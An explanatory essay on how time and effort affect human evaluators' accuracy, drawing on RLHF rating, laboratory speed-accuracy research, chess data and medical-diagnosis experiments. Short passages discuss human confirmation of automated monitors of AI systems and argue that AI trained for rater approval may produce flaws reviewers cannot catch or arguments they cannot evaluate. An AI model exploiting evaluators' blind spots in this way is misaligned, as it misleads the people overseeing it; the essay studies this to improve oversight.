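# How the accuracy of human evaluators changes with time and effort

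## Why evaluator time matters, and three ways to measure its effect

An evaluator is a person who judges whether an output, case or item is correct or acceptable, such as a radiologist reading a scan, a patent examiner reading an application, or a contractor choosing the better of two chatbot answers. Evaluators with more time tend to make fewer mistakes, but how many fewer varies widely between tasks, and on some tasks the difference is hard to detect. Heitz (2014), in *The speed-accuracy tradeoff*, dates the first measurement of this relationship in choices to 1911, when Henmon asked people which of two lines was longer and sorted their answers by how long each one took. The relationship now matters in practice to AI developers, who train and check their systems on human judgments and have to decide how long a judgment should take.

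### Where human judgments enter AI training

A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, first learns from a large body of text. Developers then shape its behaviour, and the best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A rater reads a request and two answers from the model, then picks the better answer. A separate program, the reward model, learns from many such choices to predict which answers raters will prefer, and developers train the language model to produce those answers. Raters' mistakes therefore affect what the language model learns. If raters regularly prefer a fluent wrong answer to a clumsy right one, the reward model learns to give fluent answers higher scores, and the language model learns to produce them.

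Human evaluators do more than rate pairs of answers. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, describes human judgments at every stage, from choosing training data to auditing AI systems and monitoring them in use. It lists "limited attention and throughput" among five bottlenecks in human supervision. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, expects people to have a role even where software does most of the monitoring. In its *Cognitive Science* agenda, automated filters flag suspicious actions by an AI system, and a person confirms the alarm before anyone takes a costly step in response.

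When the material is long, these judgments take minutes. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) reports 419 seconds for a plain choice between two long answers, and 455 when annotators also marked particular passages. Speed also varies between people doing the same work. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), annotators compared 60 pairs of roughly 500-word stories on six dimensions, and the median time per pair ranged from 108 seconds for the fastest annotator to 418 for the slowest. At those speeds, the fastest would complete about 33 pairs an hour and the slowest fewer than nine.

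### Longer judgments or more of them

That gap in output makes time per judgment a design choice. A developer with money for 1,000 hours of rating can buy 30,000 judgments at two minutes each, or 6,000 at ten. If the quick judgments contain more errors, they could harm the model trained on them. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) cites several studies in which noisy or flipped labels badly degraded the trained model. But the extra time for longer judgments could instead go to having several people judge the same item, an option that *Minority Reports* (2025) analyses for image labels. If three people are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 78% of the time, so tripling one person's time would have to raise their accuracy above 78% to be the better choice. Independence is a demanding condition, because people who lack the same piece of knowledge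 go wrong together. Changing the task may also help. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), annotators who compared two outputs picked out the better work more reliably, and in less time, than annotators who scored against an expert's checklist.

In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) trained a language model on simple two-way classification tasks using different mixes of good and poor labels, with hypothetical prices of $1 per good label and 10 cents per poor one. The best mix in this study depended on the budget. Poor labels alone gave the best results at $64 or less, and good labels alone did so at $1,024 or more. At $256 to $512, the best plan was a large batch of poor labels followed by a smaller batch of good ones. However, the poor labels came from a small language model, and hurried people may make mistakes in a different pattern.

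AISI invites research on the open question of whether giving human raters more time to reflect helps or hurts alignment (getting AI systems to do what people want), given that slower raters produce less training data. The question is part of the research agenda of the Alignment Project, a fund of over £15 million. A related question is whether people can learn how long to spend on each item. In theory they should be quick on both very easy and very hard choices. *Strategically managing learning during perceptual decision making* (Masís, Chapman and colleagues, 2023), which the agenda cites for this claim, illustrates it with two quizzes that pay for every right answer. Someone who knows the subject should take a little time over each question, but someone who knows nothing about it should guess as fast as possible, because thinking will not help and leaves less time for the other questions.

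But answering slowly can also help with learning, which is the main subject of that paper. Masís and colleagues trained rats to tell two objects apart for water. The rats began at a pace much too slow to earn the most water per minute, but the slow pace helped them learn the task and earn more water later. However, each rat found out after every answer whether it had been right. A rater who never gets this feedback can expect to learn much less from going slowly.

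*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports data that seem to bear directly on AISI's question. The researchers collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on safety-related tasks and recorded how long each item took. Substantially longer times did not consistently go with higher accuracy. This does not show that extra time is wasted on such tasks, because the platform recorded the raters' time but did not set it.

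### Accuracy, errors and confidence

Suppose an evaluator checks 100 AI answers, of which 20 contain a mistake. She approves 6 of the faulty answers (misses) and rejects 4 of the sound ones (false alarms). Her accuracy, the share of answers she judges correctly, is 90%.

High accuracy can hide an evaluator's failure to find faults. If only 1 answer in 100 is faulty, an evaluator who approves everything unread is 99% accurate but misses every fault. AISI expects roughly this mix for people who audit AI systems, and it is hard to stay attentive when nearly everything is fine. Extra time may also affect one kind of error and not the other. With another ten minutes, an evaluator may catch more real faults, or may only object to more answers that are fine.

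Calibration is the agreement between how sure people say they are and how often they are right. When a well-calibrated evaluator says she is 80% sure of her verdicts, about 80% of them are correct. An evaluator who is 90% sure on average but right 75% of the time is overconfident by 15 points. Confidence can change without a matching change in accuracy. If a second hour of work raises an evaluator's accuracy from 75% to 76% and her average confidence from 80% to 90%, her overconfidence grows from 5 points to 14, and her stated confidence becomes a less reliable guide to her accuracy.

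### Allotted, chosen and added time

Studies of evaluator time differ in who decides how long the evaluator takes. Allotted time is the time that an experimenter, a rule or a deadline allows. In *Global gain modulation generates time-dependent urgency during perceptual choice in humans*, 21 people judged which way a cloud of dots was moving. In one condition they could take as long as they liked. In the other, the penalty for answering later than 1.4 seconds was ten times the penalty for a wrong answer. With the deadline, median response time fell from 1.19 to 0.70 seconds, and accuracy fell from 86.8% to 77.8%. The same people judged equally difficult dots in both conditions, so the deadline caused the drop in accuracy.

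A deadline does more than shorten thinking time. *The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics* (Spiliopoulos and Ortmann, 2017) reports that people in a hurry take in less information, take it in faster and attend to fewer features of the options. Even a false impression of time pressure can change what they do. Laboratory researchers can partly avoid this by showing the item and then signalling, at a moment the participant cannot predict, that an answer is due. Because people cannot plan for the signal, they approach every item in the same way, and an early signal just cuts their thinking short. Heitz cites a comparison of the two methods, with the same people on the same task, in which the results agreed surprisingly well, though performance was somewhat lower with the signals. Psychologists use experiments like these to draw the curve of accuracy against time. Outside the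 laboratory, allotted time is also an imperfect measure because people given 20 minutes may not use all of them.

Chosen time is how long the evaluator decides to take. Economists call it endogenous, and they call allotted time exogenous. Chosen time is very easy to record, as Spiliopoulos and Ortmann point out, because a computer can log it without the participant noticing. Most of the data AI developers have on their raters' time is probably of this kind. Chosen time alone can't be used to measure the effect of extra time, because people don't decide at random how long to spend on each item.

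Researchers can also add time after a first answer. The evaluator commits to a verdict, then gets longer with the same item and a chance to revise. This lets researchers compare two answers from one person on one item, so differences in difficulty between items don't affect the comparison. Some economists use a similar method, collecting provisional choices at several points in a single decision. However, people may stick to a verdict they have already given, which makes the extra time look useless, or they may take the invitation to revise as a hint that they were wrong. To attribute a change in accuracy to the extra time, a study needs a second group that can revise but gets no extra time.

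### Why slow answers look worse than they are

In this example, which uses invented numbers, an evaluator has 100 easy items and 100 hard ones. She answers each easy item in 1 minute and gets 95% right. She spends 5 minutes on each hard item and gets 65% right, but would have got 55% right if she had stopped after 1 minute.

| Items | Time she takes per item | Her accuracy | Her accuracy if she always stopped at 1 minute |
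|---|---|---|---|
| 100 easy | 1 minute | 95% | 95% |
| 100 hard | 5 minutes | 65% | 55% |
| All 200 | 3 minutes on average | 80% | 75% |

A log of her work contains everything in this table except the last column. In the log, her slow answers are 30 points less accurate than her fast ones. That gap combines two opposite effects. At 1 minute, she is 40 points less accurate on the hard items than on the easy ones (55% against 95%), and the extra 4 minutes raise her accuracy on the hard items by 10 points. This is the selection problem, which arises because she chooses which items get more time and gives it to the ones she is most likely to get wrong. A manager who saw only the log might conclude that long deliberation does harm and impose a one-minute limit, which would lower her accuracy on the hard items by 10 points.

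Knowing the true effect is still not enough to decide how long an evaluator should take. In 600 minutes, she made 200 judgments with 80% accuracy. At one minute each, she would have made 600 judgments on the same mix of items with 75% accuracy. The extra time improves accuracy, but whether it is worthwhile depends on the value of having three times as much data, which is AISI's question again.

Selection can bias the estimate in the opposite direction when we compare different people. Slower workers may be more conscientious and would do better at any speed. If so, a log makes extra time look more useful than it is.

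Data from professional chess show the problem. In *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions*, Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2022) analysed more than 80,000 moves from almost 1,600 games, using a chess program far stronger than any human to find the best move in each position. Among moves by the same player in the same game, each extra minute of thought was associated with a 2.3-percentage-point lower chance of playing the best move. The program also supplied two measures of difficulty: how many positions it had to search, and how much better the best move was than the second best. Adjusting for these and for the time left on the player's clock reduced the figure to 1.6 points. Difficulty therefore explains part of the apparent harm from thinking longer, and it may well explain more, since a position that is hard for a program need not be hard for a grandmaster.

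Sunde and colleagues attribute the remainder to selection, not to thinking making moves worse. They argue that thinking longer does bring in information, but that two kinds of selection outweigh this benefit. Players stop early when the signs strongly favour one move, and they stop early in positions they grasp quickly. In other data, adjusting for difficulty leaves no remainder. *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference* (Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues, 2015) examined two experiments on choices between options of different value. After accounting for how strongly people preferred one option to the other, it found no evidence that either type of choice was systematically faster.

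An analyst can make the mistake even in an experiment that allots time, by sorting the answers within a single condition by speed. Heitz simulated deadlines of 225, 325 and 425 milliseconds with accuracies of 50%, 70% and 90%, so accuracy rose with the time allowed. But within any one deadline, slower answers could be more accurate than faster ones, equally accurate or less accurate, depending on whether the simulated errors tended to be quick or slow.

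### What evidence from chess and medicine can tell us about judging AI

Measuring evaluators' accuracy requires knowing the right answers, but AI developers often want human judgment on questions where nobody knows them. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) recommends starting with questions whose answers the experimenters know and the judges do not. Medicine, chess and laboratory psychology all have such questions. A later test or a panel of specialists can settle a diagnosis, a chess program can find the best move, and in experiments where people judge which way dots on a screen are drifting, the experimenter sets the direction. Researchers in these fields have also recorded how long people took to answer.

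Accuracy may not apply to some judgments about AI, because preference data often has no true label (*Users as Annotators*, 2025). *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that many raters' answers do not express a preference at all. It reports that dropping the most inconsistent raters from existing data flipped the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. More time might make such raters more consistent or change their opinions, but neither is the same as being right more often. AISI's version of the problem avoids this by assuming that each output has a quality that someone could in principle know. The evidence from chess and medicine bears on judgments of that kind, such as whether a program runs or a citation supports a claim.

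Even when a question has a right answer, AI systems may make unfamiliar kinds of mistakes. Developers train these systems to win raters' approval, a pressure that has no equivalent when radiologists look for tumours. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), which concerns AI systems that carry out safety research, argues that this kind of pressure leaves behind the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to catch. It adds that these mistakes may not resemble human ones, and that some of the arguments may be beyond people's ability to evaluate. Extra time helps an evaluator find flaws she is able to notice, but it does little to help her judge an argument she cannot follow. If the answer reads well, more time may only make her more confident in it.

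Doctors and grandmasters also know the field they are judging, while AISI assumes a model that knows more than its raters. Those raters are more like the evaluators in Recchia, Mangat and colleagues' experiments (*Confirmation bias*, 2025), who knew only that the AI was right most of the time.

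## Quick laboratory decisions: the shape of the curve and why it flattens

Psychologists have measured how allotted time affects accuracy most closely in decisions that take a few seconds or less, such as whether a letter was on a short list. Accuracy climbs steeply at first, then levels off below 100%. A simple model of how people gather evidence reproduces this curve. It also explains how an evaluator can become much more confident but only slightly more accurate, and why her slowest answers may be her least accurate even when more thinking time improves accuracy.

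### Answering on a signal

To draw the curve, researchers have to control when people answer. In an experiment by Reed (1976), participants saw one, two or four letters in turn and then a test letter. Between 7 and 4,104 milliseconds later, a signal told them to say at once whether the test letter had been in the set. Ratcliff (1978) later used this experiment to test his model in *A Theory of Memory Retrieval*. Experimenters typically accept only answers that come within a short window after the signal, which *On the temporal dynamics of spatial stimulus-response transfer* puts at 300 milliseconds or less.

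Reed had introduced the method three years earlier to test a rival explanation of the trade-off. On that theory, hurried people guess on some items and answer others with full care, and time pressure only changes how often they guess. The signal prevented quick guesses because people could not answer before it came. Heitz recounts that accuracy still rose with time, so people who have to answer early can draw on partial information.

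Researchers usually plot accuracy as d′ ("d-prime"), which measures how well a person tells two kinds of item apart, whatever her general tendency to say yes or no. A d′ of 0 means pure guessing. For someone who favours neither answer, a d′ of 1 corresponds to 69% correct, 2 to 84% and 3 to 93%. The standard equation for the curve comes from Wickelgren (1977):

d′(t) = L(1 − exp(−b(t − t₀)))

Here t is the time from when the item appears to when the person answers. Until t₀ she performs at chance, so d′ is zero. After that, d′ rises toward a ceiling, L, at a rate set by b. At 1/b seconds after t₀, d′ has reached 63% of L.

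These three quantities can vary separately. Heitz describes an experiment he ran with Engle, in which people with high and low working-memory scores named the middle letter of strings such as HHSHH under deadlines of 200 to 700 milliseconds. Both groups needed about the same amount of time to begin beating chance and seemed to reach the same maximum accuracy, but the high scorers improved faster in between. A test at a single short deadline would have made the low scorers look less able, when they only needed more time.

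For the one-letter sets in Reed's experiment, Ratcliff put t₀ at 220 milliseconds and the ceiling at a d′ of 3.2, or about 95% correct for someone who favours neither answer. Ratcliff's curve has a slightly different form from Wickelgren's. An exponential curve with the same start and ceiling, which reaches the 63% point at the same moment, has a b of about 7.6 per second. On either curve, accuracy rose nearly two-thirds of the way to its ceiling in the first 0.13 seconds after t₀.

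### How noisy evidence produces the curve

Ratcliff derived his curve from what psychologists now call the drift-diffusion model. In this model, a person looking at an item takes in a stream of small pieces of evidence, some for one answer and some for the other, and keeps a running total. The total drifts in one direction on average but fluctuates randomly. When the signal comes, she gives whichever answer has more evidence.

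An evaluator has to decide whether each item is sound or faulty. On an average item, her evidence favours the right answer by m units per minute, so the total after t minutes is mt. Individual totals vary around that average for two reasons. The first is moment-to-moment noise, which partly cancels out, so its standard deviation grows only with the square root of time, as s√t. The second is that items differ in how strongly their evidence favours the right answer, with a standard deviation of n units per minute. This variation never cancels out, because an item whose evidence favours the wrong answer in the first minute still favours it in the tenth, so its standard deviation after t minutes is nt.

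The total therefore has mean mt and variance s²t + n²t². She is right whenever it falls on the correct side of zero, so dividing the mean by the standard deviation gives

accuracy = Φ(m / √(s²/t + n²))

where Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns a number of standard deviations into a probability. Φ(0) is 50%, Φ(1) is 84% and Φ(2) is 98%. Ratcliff's equation for d′ has the same form. The table gives the results for m = 1 and s = 2, with and without item-to-item variation.

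| Time per item | Accuracy with n = 1 | Accuracy with n = 0 | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 67% | 69% | 2 |
| 4 minutes | 76% | 84% | 8 |
| 16 minutes | 81% | 98% | 16 |
| No limit | 84% | 100% | 16 |

Even with n = 0 the returns diminish, because she has to quadruple her time to double the number of standard deviations between herself and chance. With n = 1 they diminish much faster. Each minute between the first and the fourth adds about 3 points, but each minute between the fourth and the sixteenth adds less than half a point. The curve bends at around s²/n² minutes, when the two kinds of variation are equally large. This is 4 minutes for this evaluator and, based on Ratcliff's figures, about 0.2 seconds for people recognising letters.

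Wickelgren's exponential curve flattens sooner than Ratcliff's. One second after t₀, the exponential version of Reed's curve has practically reached its ceiling, while Ratcliff's version is still 9% below it. In Ratcliff's version, the remaining gap roughly halves each time the allotted time doubles. Someone who fitted an exponential to short judgments could therefore underestimate the gains from longer ones, although those gains would be small.

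### The ceiling and misleading evidence

As time increases, s²/t approaches zero and accuracy approaches Φ(m/n), which is 84% in the example. The strength of the evidence varies between items with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, so the evidence points the right way (above zero) for 84% of items and the wrong way for the other 16%. That 16% would include wrong answers that read well and right answers that look clumsy.

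On such items, the evaluator becomes less accurate with more time. If the evidence favours the wrong answer by 1 unit per minute, she gets the item right 31% of the time after 1 minute, 16% after 4 minutes and 2% after 16. Her overall accuracy still rises, because she gains more on the items where the evidence favours the right answer than she loses on these. When her overall accuracy reaches its ceiling, she may still be taking in evidence as fast as ever and settling more firmly on the wrong verdict on these items.

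Ratcliff included item-to-item variation because people remember some items better than others, and because without it the model would predict that d′ grows without limit as people take more time. The assumption deserves some suspicion because the model needs it to avoid an absurd prediction. However, Ratcliff had already fixed s and n when he fitted a different kind of experiment, in which people answered in their own time, and he kept those values for Reed's data. He still had to choose the height of the ceiling to fit Reed's data, but the earlier values determined the shape of the curve's approach to it, and that shape matched the data closely.

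The formula can also be used to compare longer judgments with more judgments. Suppose two evaluators spend 8 minutes each on an item and add up their evidence. If the same items mislead both of them, the pair reaches 81% accuracy, the same as one evaluator working alone for 16 minutes. If each is misled independently of the other, the pair reaches 88%, more than either could reach alone in any amount of time.

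### Confidence that grows faster than accuracy

An evaluator can notice moment-to-moment noise because it makes her waver. Misleading evidence is harder to notice because it is consistent. Suppose she knows m and s but assumes n is zero. Before starting, she would expect the accuracies in the table's third column, but she would get those in the second. Going from 1 minute per item to 16 raises the accuracy she expects by 29 points and her actual accuracy by 14. Her overconfidence grows from 2 points to 16.

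This prediction assumes that the evaluator ignores n, and the response-signal experiments do not establish that people do. People may also have other cues. Ratcliff suggests that people who are free to take their time treat slowness as a warning and report less confidence in slow comparisons. That would limit an evaluator's confidence on items she finds difficult, but it would not help much with an item that misleads her quickly and clearly. It also does not help when someone else sets the time, because the 16 minutes she spends on an item are then unrelated to how hard it was.

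### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

An evaluator who chooses how long to take needs a rule for stopping. In the simplest version of the drift-diffusion model, she stops as soon as her running total of evidence reaches a fixed threshold for either answer. *The Diffusion Decision Model* (Ratcliff and McKoon, 2008) reviews experiments in which telling people to be fast or accurate changed how much evidence they required, while the difficulty of the item changed the quality of the evidence.

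Stopping at a threshold uses time more efficiently than spending a fixed time on each item. With m = 1, s = 2 and n = 0, an evaluator who stops at 4 units of evidence is right 88% of the time and takes 3 minutes on average. If she spent exactly 3 minutes on every item, she would be right 81% of the time, and she would need about 5.6 minutes per item to reach 88%. The threshold lets her save time on items where strong evidence arrives early and spend it on the others. Heitz traces this idea to Abraham Wald and Alan Turing, who worked independently on how to decide from samples, for example whether a batch of goods has too many defects to accept.

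A private threshold can also flatten a response-signal curve. Heitz points out that when the signal comes late, people may have already decided and just be waiting to answer. If the evaluator above did this, her curve would level off at 88%, even though her evidence never misleads her. A flat curve alone therefore doesn't show whether an evaluator has stopped looking or has misleading evidence. Instructions or pay that encouraged her to keep going might help if she has stopped looking, but if her evidence is misleading, she needs different evidence.

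According to *Fast and slow errors*, the simplest form of the model predicts that quick and slow answers are equally accurate when the threshold is fixed and the items are equally difficult. The odds that she is right depend only on how high the threshold is when she reaches it. For a threshold of B, they are exp(2mB/s²) to 1. At B = 4, the odds are 7.4 to 1, or an 88% chance of being right. If her threshold has dropped to 2 by the time she answers, the odds are 2.7 to 1, or 73%.

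Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2018), in *Speed, Accuracy, and the Optimal Timing of Choices*, explain why a sensible person would let the threshold drop. In their model, someone chooses between two options, loses a constant amount of utility for each moment of thought, and does not know in advance how much better one option is than the other. If her evidence is still nearly balanced after a long time, the options are probably almost equally good, so more thought is unlikely to gain her much and she would lose little by choosing wrongly. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that the best threshold shrinks towards zero, eventually in inverse proportion to the time spent. Someone who knew the size of the difference from the start would instead treat balanced evidence as bad luck and carry on with the same threshold.

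The selection problem also lowers the accuracy of her late answers, because they come mostly from close choices. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that, for a person whose expectations about the choices are correct, the two effects together always outweigh the benefit of more information. Her average accuracy therefore does not rise with the time she chooses to take, and typically falls. Yet she would do better on any given choice if someone forced her to wait longer. For the same person on the same task, accuracy can thus rise with allotted time but fall with chosen time.

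In Fudenberg and colleagues' model, the evidence always favours the better option in the long run, so an evaluator with enough time would get every answer right. Her slow answers can still be her least accurate, so this result does not depend on misleading evidence.

The argument for giving up on close calls applies less well to someone checking for faults. A shopper who can barely tell two products apart loses little by picking the wrong one, but a fault that is hard to see can do as much damage as an obvious one. Fudenberg and colleagues discuss earlier work by Bather on a problem more like fault-checking, in which the person knows what is at stake but not how strong her evidence will be. The best threshold still shrinks to zero, but more slowly, in proportion to 1/√t. A fault-checker should keep checking longer than a shopper would, but she should also eventually stop, because a long wait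 without a clear result suggests that she is unlikely to learn much more.

Experiments give this account some support. In many laboratory studies cited by Fudenberg and colleagues, and in Sunde and colleagues' chess data, people's slower choices were less often right. Fudenberg and colleagues also fitted several thresholds to individual participants' choices and response times. An approximation to the optimal shrinking threshold described more participants than either a constant threshold or one that fell exponentially, but they had too little data for a formal comparison with the exact optimal threshold. The relationship between speed and accuracy often reverses when researchers compare different people. On puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, people who respond faster are less likely to be right. The model allows for this if those people are less willing to spend time thinking, because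 that lowers the threshold at every moment.

### Whether to hurry through the hardest items

Another prediction is about how long to spend on batches of different difficulty. Masís and colleagues assume that a decision-maker wants as many rewards per minute as possible, which leads to the advice AISI cites, to answer both very easy and very hard items quickly. Their formulas for error rate and decision time let us work out an example. Suppose that an evaluator spends a fixed one minute per item opening it and recording her verdict. Her noise is s = 2, nothing misleads her, and all the items in a batch are equally difficult.

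| Evidence per minute in the batch | Best average thinking time if errors cost nothing | Best average thinking time if each error cancels a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| m = 0.5 (very hard) | 1 second (52% right) | 58 seconds (62% right) |
| m = 3 (intermediate) | 11 seconds (80% right) | 27 seconds (92% right) |
| m = 20 (very easy) | 2 seconds (over 99% right) | 2 seconds (over 99% right) |

The middle column matches the advice, because half her guesses on the very hard batch earn a reward anyway. In the right-hand column, a guess earns nothing on average, so the advice reverses for very hard items and they deserve the most time. Wrong labels can damage a model in training, so raters' work is probably more like the right-hand column than a quiz without penalties. If raters are allowed to skip items, skipping the very hard ones could be even better.

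The advice also assumes the evaluator can tell how hard an item is before spending much time on it. She soon learns this if all the items in a batch are equally hard, but in a mixed batch she has to judge each one's difficulty from the evidence as it comes in, which is the problem Fudenberg and colleagues analyse.

People and animals in laboratories often respond at close to the speed that maximises reward. Heitz cites several experiments in which people's thresholds nearly matched the best one, even when the experimenters changed the best threshold between blocks of trials. One way to change it is to lengthen the pause between items. Hurrying then gains fewer extra items, so responding more slowly and accurately earns more reward, and people do slow down. Even the most responsive participants may need 20 trials to adjust, and some never do.

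By the end of training, 15 of Masís and colleagues' 26 rats earned more than 99% of the water that their eyesight allowed. At the start, one typical rat had given up over 20% of its possible earnings. The trained rats are only a weak test of the advice about very hard items, because they all did the same task and differed only in how well they could see the objects, and the best response times for the error rates they reached were not far apart. Masís and colleagues say they do not know whether the rats would do as well over a wider range. They also mention an earlier study with a similar task, in which rats took longer to decide when the penalty for an error increased, the same direction of change as between the two columns of the table.

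### From seconds to hours

The worked examples use minutes as an arbitrary unit, but decisions in the experiments behind the formula took seconds. Several of the formula's assumptions become less plausible as tasks get longer.

The formula assumes that every minute of evidence is equally informative, which is not quite true even for moving dots. *Vision for the blind* fitted data from 20 people who judged the direction of such dots, and estimated that the quality of the incoming evidence improved for about 400 milliseconds before it became steady. Watamaniuk and Sekuler had earlier found that longer viewing improved accuracy only up to about 400 to 450 milliseconds. When a person reads a document, a second reading may give her little new information, so her curve could flatten much sooner than the formula predicts. In other tasks the evidence arrives unevenly. A code reviewer may learn nothing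 for half an hour and then find the line that decides her verdict, so a smooth curve describes her average over many reviews better than any single review.

Successive pieces of evidence may also resemble each other, whereas the formula assumes that the noise in one moment is independent of the noise in the next. *The samplr package* describes an alternative in which people draw correlated mental samples, so each thought tends to resemble the one before. If neighbouring samples have a correlation of 0.5, and the correlation fades steadily with distance, a long series provides about as much information as a third as many independent samples. The evaluator would still approach the same ceiling, but she would need about three times as long to get equally near it. The basic model also assumes that she remembers all the evidence she has gathered. That is reasonable over a few seconds, but someone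 who works through a long argument for an hour will forget parts of it.

Laboratory participants who learn a good stopping threshold usually make hundreds of similar decisions and get rewards or feedback. An evaluator who makes a few long judgments without feedback could easily keep stopping too early or too late for years.

Other differences could make extra time more useful on long tasks than the formula suggests. In the laboratory, people can only keep looking at the same display or searching the same memory, so m and n stay fixed. With an hour, an evaluator can run the program, look up the citation or ask a specialist. This new kind of evidence may not mislead her on the same items. If such a check cut n from 1 to 0.5 and left m unchanged, her ceiling would rise from 84% to 98%. Rereading the same answer for an extra hour would leave the ceiling at 84%.

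## Doctors diagnosing written cases

A doctor diagnosing a written case is much like an evaluator rereading an AI answer without looking anything up. The page gives the patient's history, symptoms and test results, so the doctor learns no new facts by spending longer on it. Most participants in experiments with such cases are residents (qualified doctors training in a specialty), who typically take one to three minutes per case. The results look contradictory, because the quickest diagnoses are the most accurate in some experiments, but in another, residents who had to hurry scored a third lower.

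### Haste or missing knowledge

Doctors usually think of a possible diagnosis early, because the patient resembles others they have seen, and then look for evidence to test it. Many writers on medical error blame that first step. They argue that fast, automatic recognition is prone to biases, such as diagnosing pneumonia too readily after a recent case, and that errors go uncorrected when the doctor fails to slow down and check. They therefore advise doctors to learn the common biases and to think more slowly when one might be affecting their judgment.

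This view is prominent in emergency medicine, where up to one diagnosis in five may be wrong, but *Diagnostic reasoning and cognitive error in emergency medicine* (Pelaccia, Sherbino and colleagues, 2024) rejects it. The paper argues that fast and slow thinking both draw on the same knowledge, above all memories of earlier patients, and that doctors go wrong mainly where that knowledge is limited. In tests, courses on bias have not reduced errors. Specialists in diagnostic error could not agree on which biases a written case contained, and they found twice as many when the case ended with a wrong diagnosis. One co-author, Geoff Norman of McMaster University in Canada, leads a group that ran several of the experiments below.

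Sílvia Mamede and Henk Schmidt, in Rotterdam, take a position between these two. They argue that a structured review of the first diagnosis corrects errors when a case is hard or misleading, provided the doctor knows enough to benefit.

The three views imply different positions for doctors on the laboratory curve. If doctors make mistakes because they rush, they stop on the steep part, where another minute would help a lot. If they make mistakes because they lack knowledge, they are already close to their best accuracy. For Mamede and Schmidt, the benefit of another minute depends on how hard the case is for the particular doctor and how she uses the time.

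### Quick diagnoses are often the accurate ones

In *The relationship between response time and diagnostic accuracy*, Sherbino, Dore and colleagues (2012) gave 25 written cases to 75 Canadian medical graduates who had just sat a licensing exam, and let them choose how long to take. The correlation between time and accuracy was −0.54, so quicker diagnoses tended to be more accurate. Pelaccia and colleagues treat results like this as evidence against the view that haste causes diagnostic errors.

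Because the graduates chose how long to spend on each case, the selection problem applies here, and it is hard to remove. The negative relationship between time and accuracy held within 23 of the 25 cases, where everyone read the same text, and it remained after adjusting for exam scores. Neither check rules out selection, because a case that is hard for one graduate can be easy for another. On 19 of the 25 cases, graduates with more experience of the disease were more accurate. A graduate who has seen the disease before may recognise it at once, while one who hasn't will search for longer and may still fail.

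To test whether quick doctors are just better doctors, Staal, Alsma and colleagues (2021), in *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, compared each doctor's right diagnoses with her own wrong ones. Their 117 residents, in the Netherlands and the United States, diagnosed eight cases each. Right diagnoses took 115 seconds on average and wrong ones took 129, so the link between speed and accuracy does not depend on comparing quick doctors with slow ones.

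Staal and colleagues also tried to bias the residents. Before the test, residents assessed several cases that came with a correct diagnosis, and some of the test cases resembled these but had a different cause. The attempt failed, since residents gave the planted diagnosis about as often whether or not they had seen it earlier. Errors in which residents gave the planted diagnosis took 115 seconds, the same as right diagnoses, while other errors took 136 seconds. Only 28 residents made these planted errors, so the difference may be chance, but the drift-diffusion model predicts it when evidence misleads someone quickly and clearly. Time didn't distinguish planted errors from right diagnoses, but confidence did slightly, averaging 54% for planted errors, 63% for right diagnoses and 47% for other errors.

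The same residents were about 12 points more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. But average confidence accounted for only 3% of the variation in average accuracy between residents, so a supervisor could not have identified the better diagnosticians by their confidence.

On hard material, doctors who choose to take longer can be more accurate. In *Think Twice*, by Mamede, Hautz and colleagues, physicians who spent longer on their first diagnosis of very difficult cases were somewhat more accurate (a correlation of 0.23). Graber, Hess and colleagues (2012) found a similar tendency in residents' first answers to hard exam questions. Selection could explain this too, if the slower doctors were also the more careful ones, so data on chosen time can't settle the dispute either way.

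### Instructions to hurry or take care

*The etiology of diagnostic errors* (Norman, Sherbino and colleagues, 2014) tried to vary how long doctors spent on each case. The researchers asked 96 second-year residents to diagnose 20 cases as quickly as possible without making mistakes, and asked 108 others to be careful, thorough and reflective. The careful group took 89 seconds per case and scored 45.0%, while the quick group took 69 seconds and scored 44.5%. The researchers did not assign residents at random. They tested the quick group in 2010 and the careful group in 2011, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

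In *Disrupting diagnostic reasoning*, Monteiro, Sherbino and colleagues (2015) randomly assigned 152 residents and 46 emergency physicians to work with or without instructions to hurry, and also found no effect on accuracy. Those told to hurry took 55 seconds per case and the others took 73. Interruptions added about 8 seconds and did not measurably reduce accuracy. Experience mattered far more. The emergency physicians were right 71% of the time and took 54 seconds per case, while the residents were right 43% of the time and took 65.

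In both of Norman and colleagues' groups, residents took an average of 17 seconds longer on the cases they got wrong than on those they got right. The careful group's extra 20 seconds did not lower its score, so the residents were probably slower on the cases they got wrong because they found those cases hard.

Time pressure lowered accuracy much more in Saudi Arabia. In 2013, experimenters at three hospitals there randomly divided 42 senior residents into two groups and gave both groups eight cases. After each case, residents in one group saw a message saying they were behind schedule. They took 96 seconds per case and scored an average of 0.33 out of 1, while the other group took 152 seconds and averaged 0.51.

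The formula behind the laboratory curve gives a rough idea of how large these effects should be, although it assumes two possible answers and a diagnosis has many more. In the earlier worked example, where some items mislead the evaluator, 30% more time adds only 1 or 2 points to her accuracy if she starts with 1 to 4 minutes per item. Norman and colleagues could not have detected a gain that small, since chance alone could shift the difference between their groups by about 3 points either way. Their results therefore rule out only a large benefit from 20 extra seconds.

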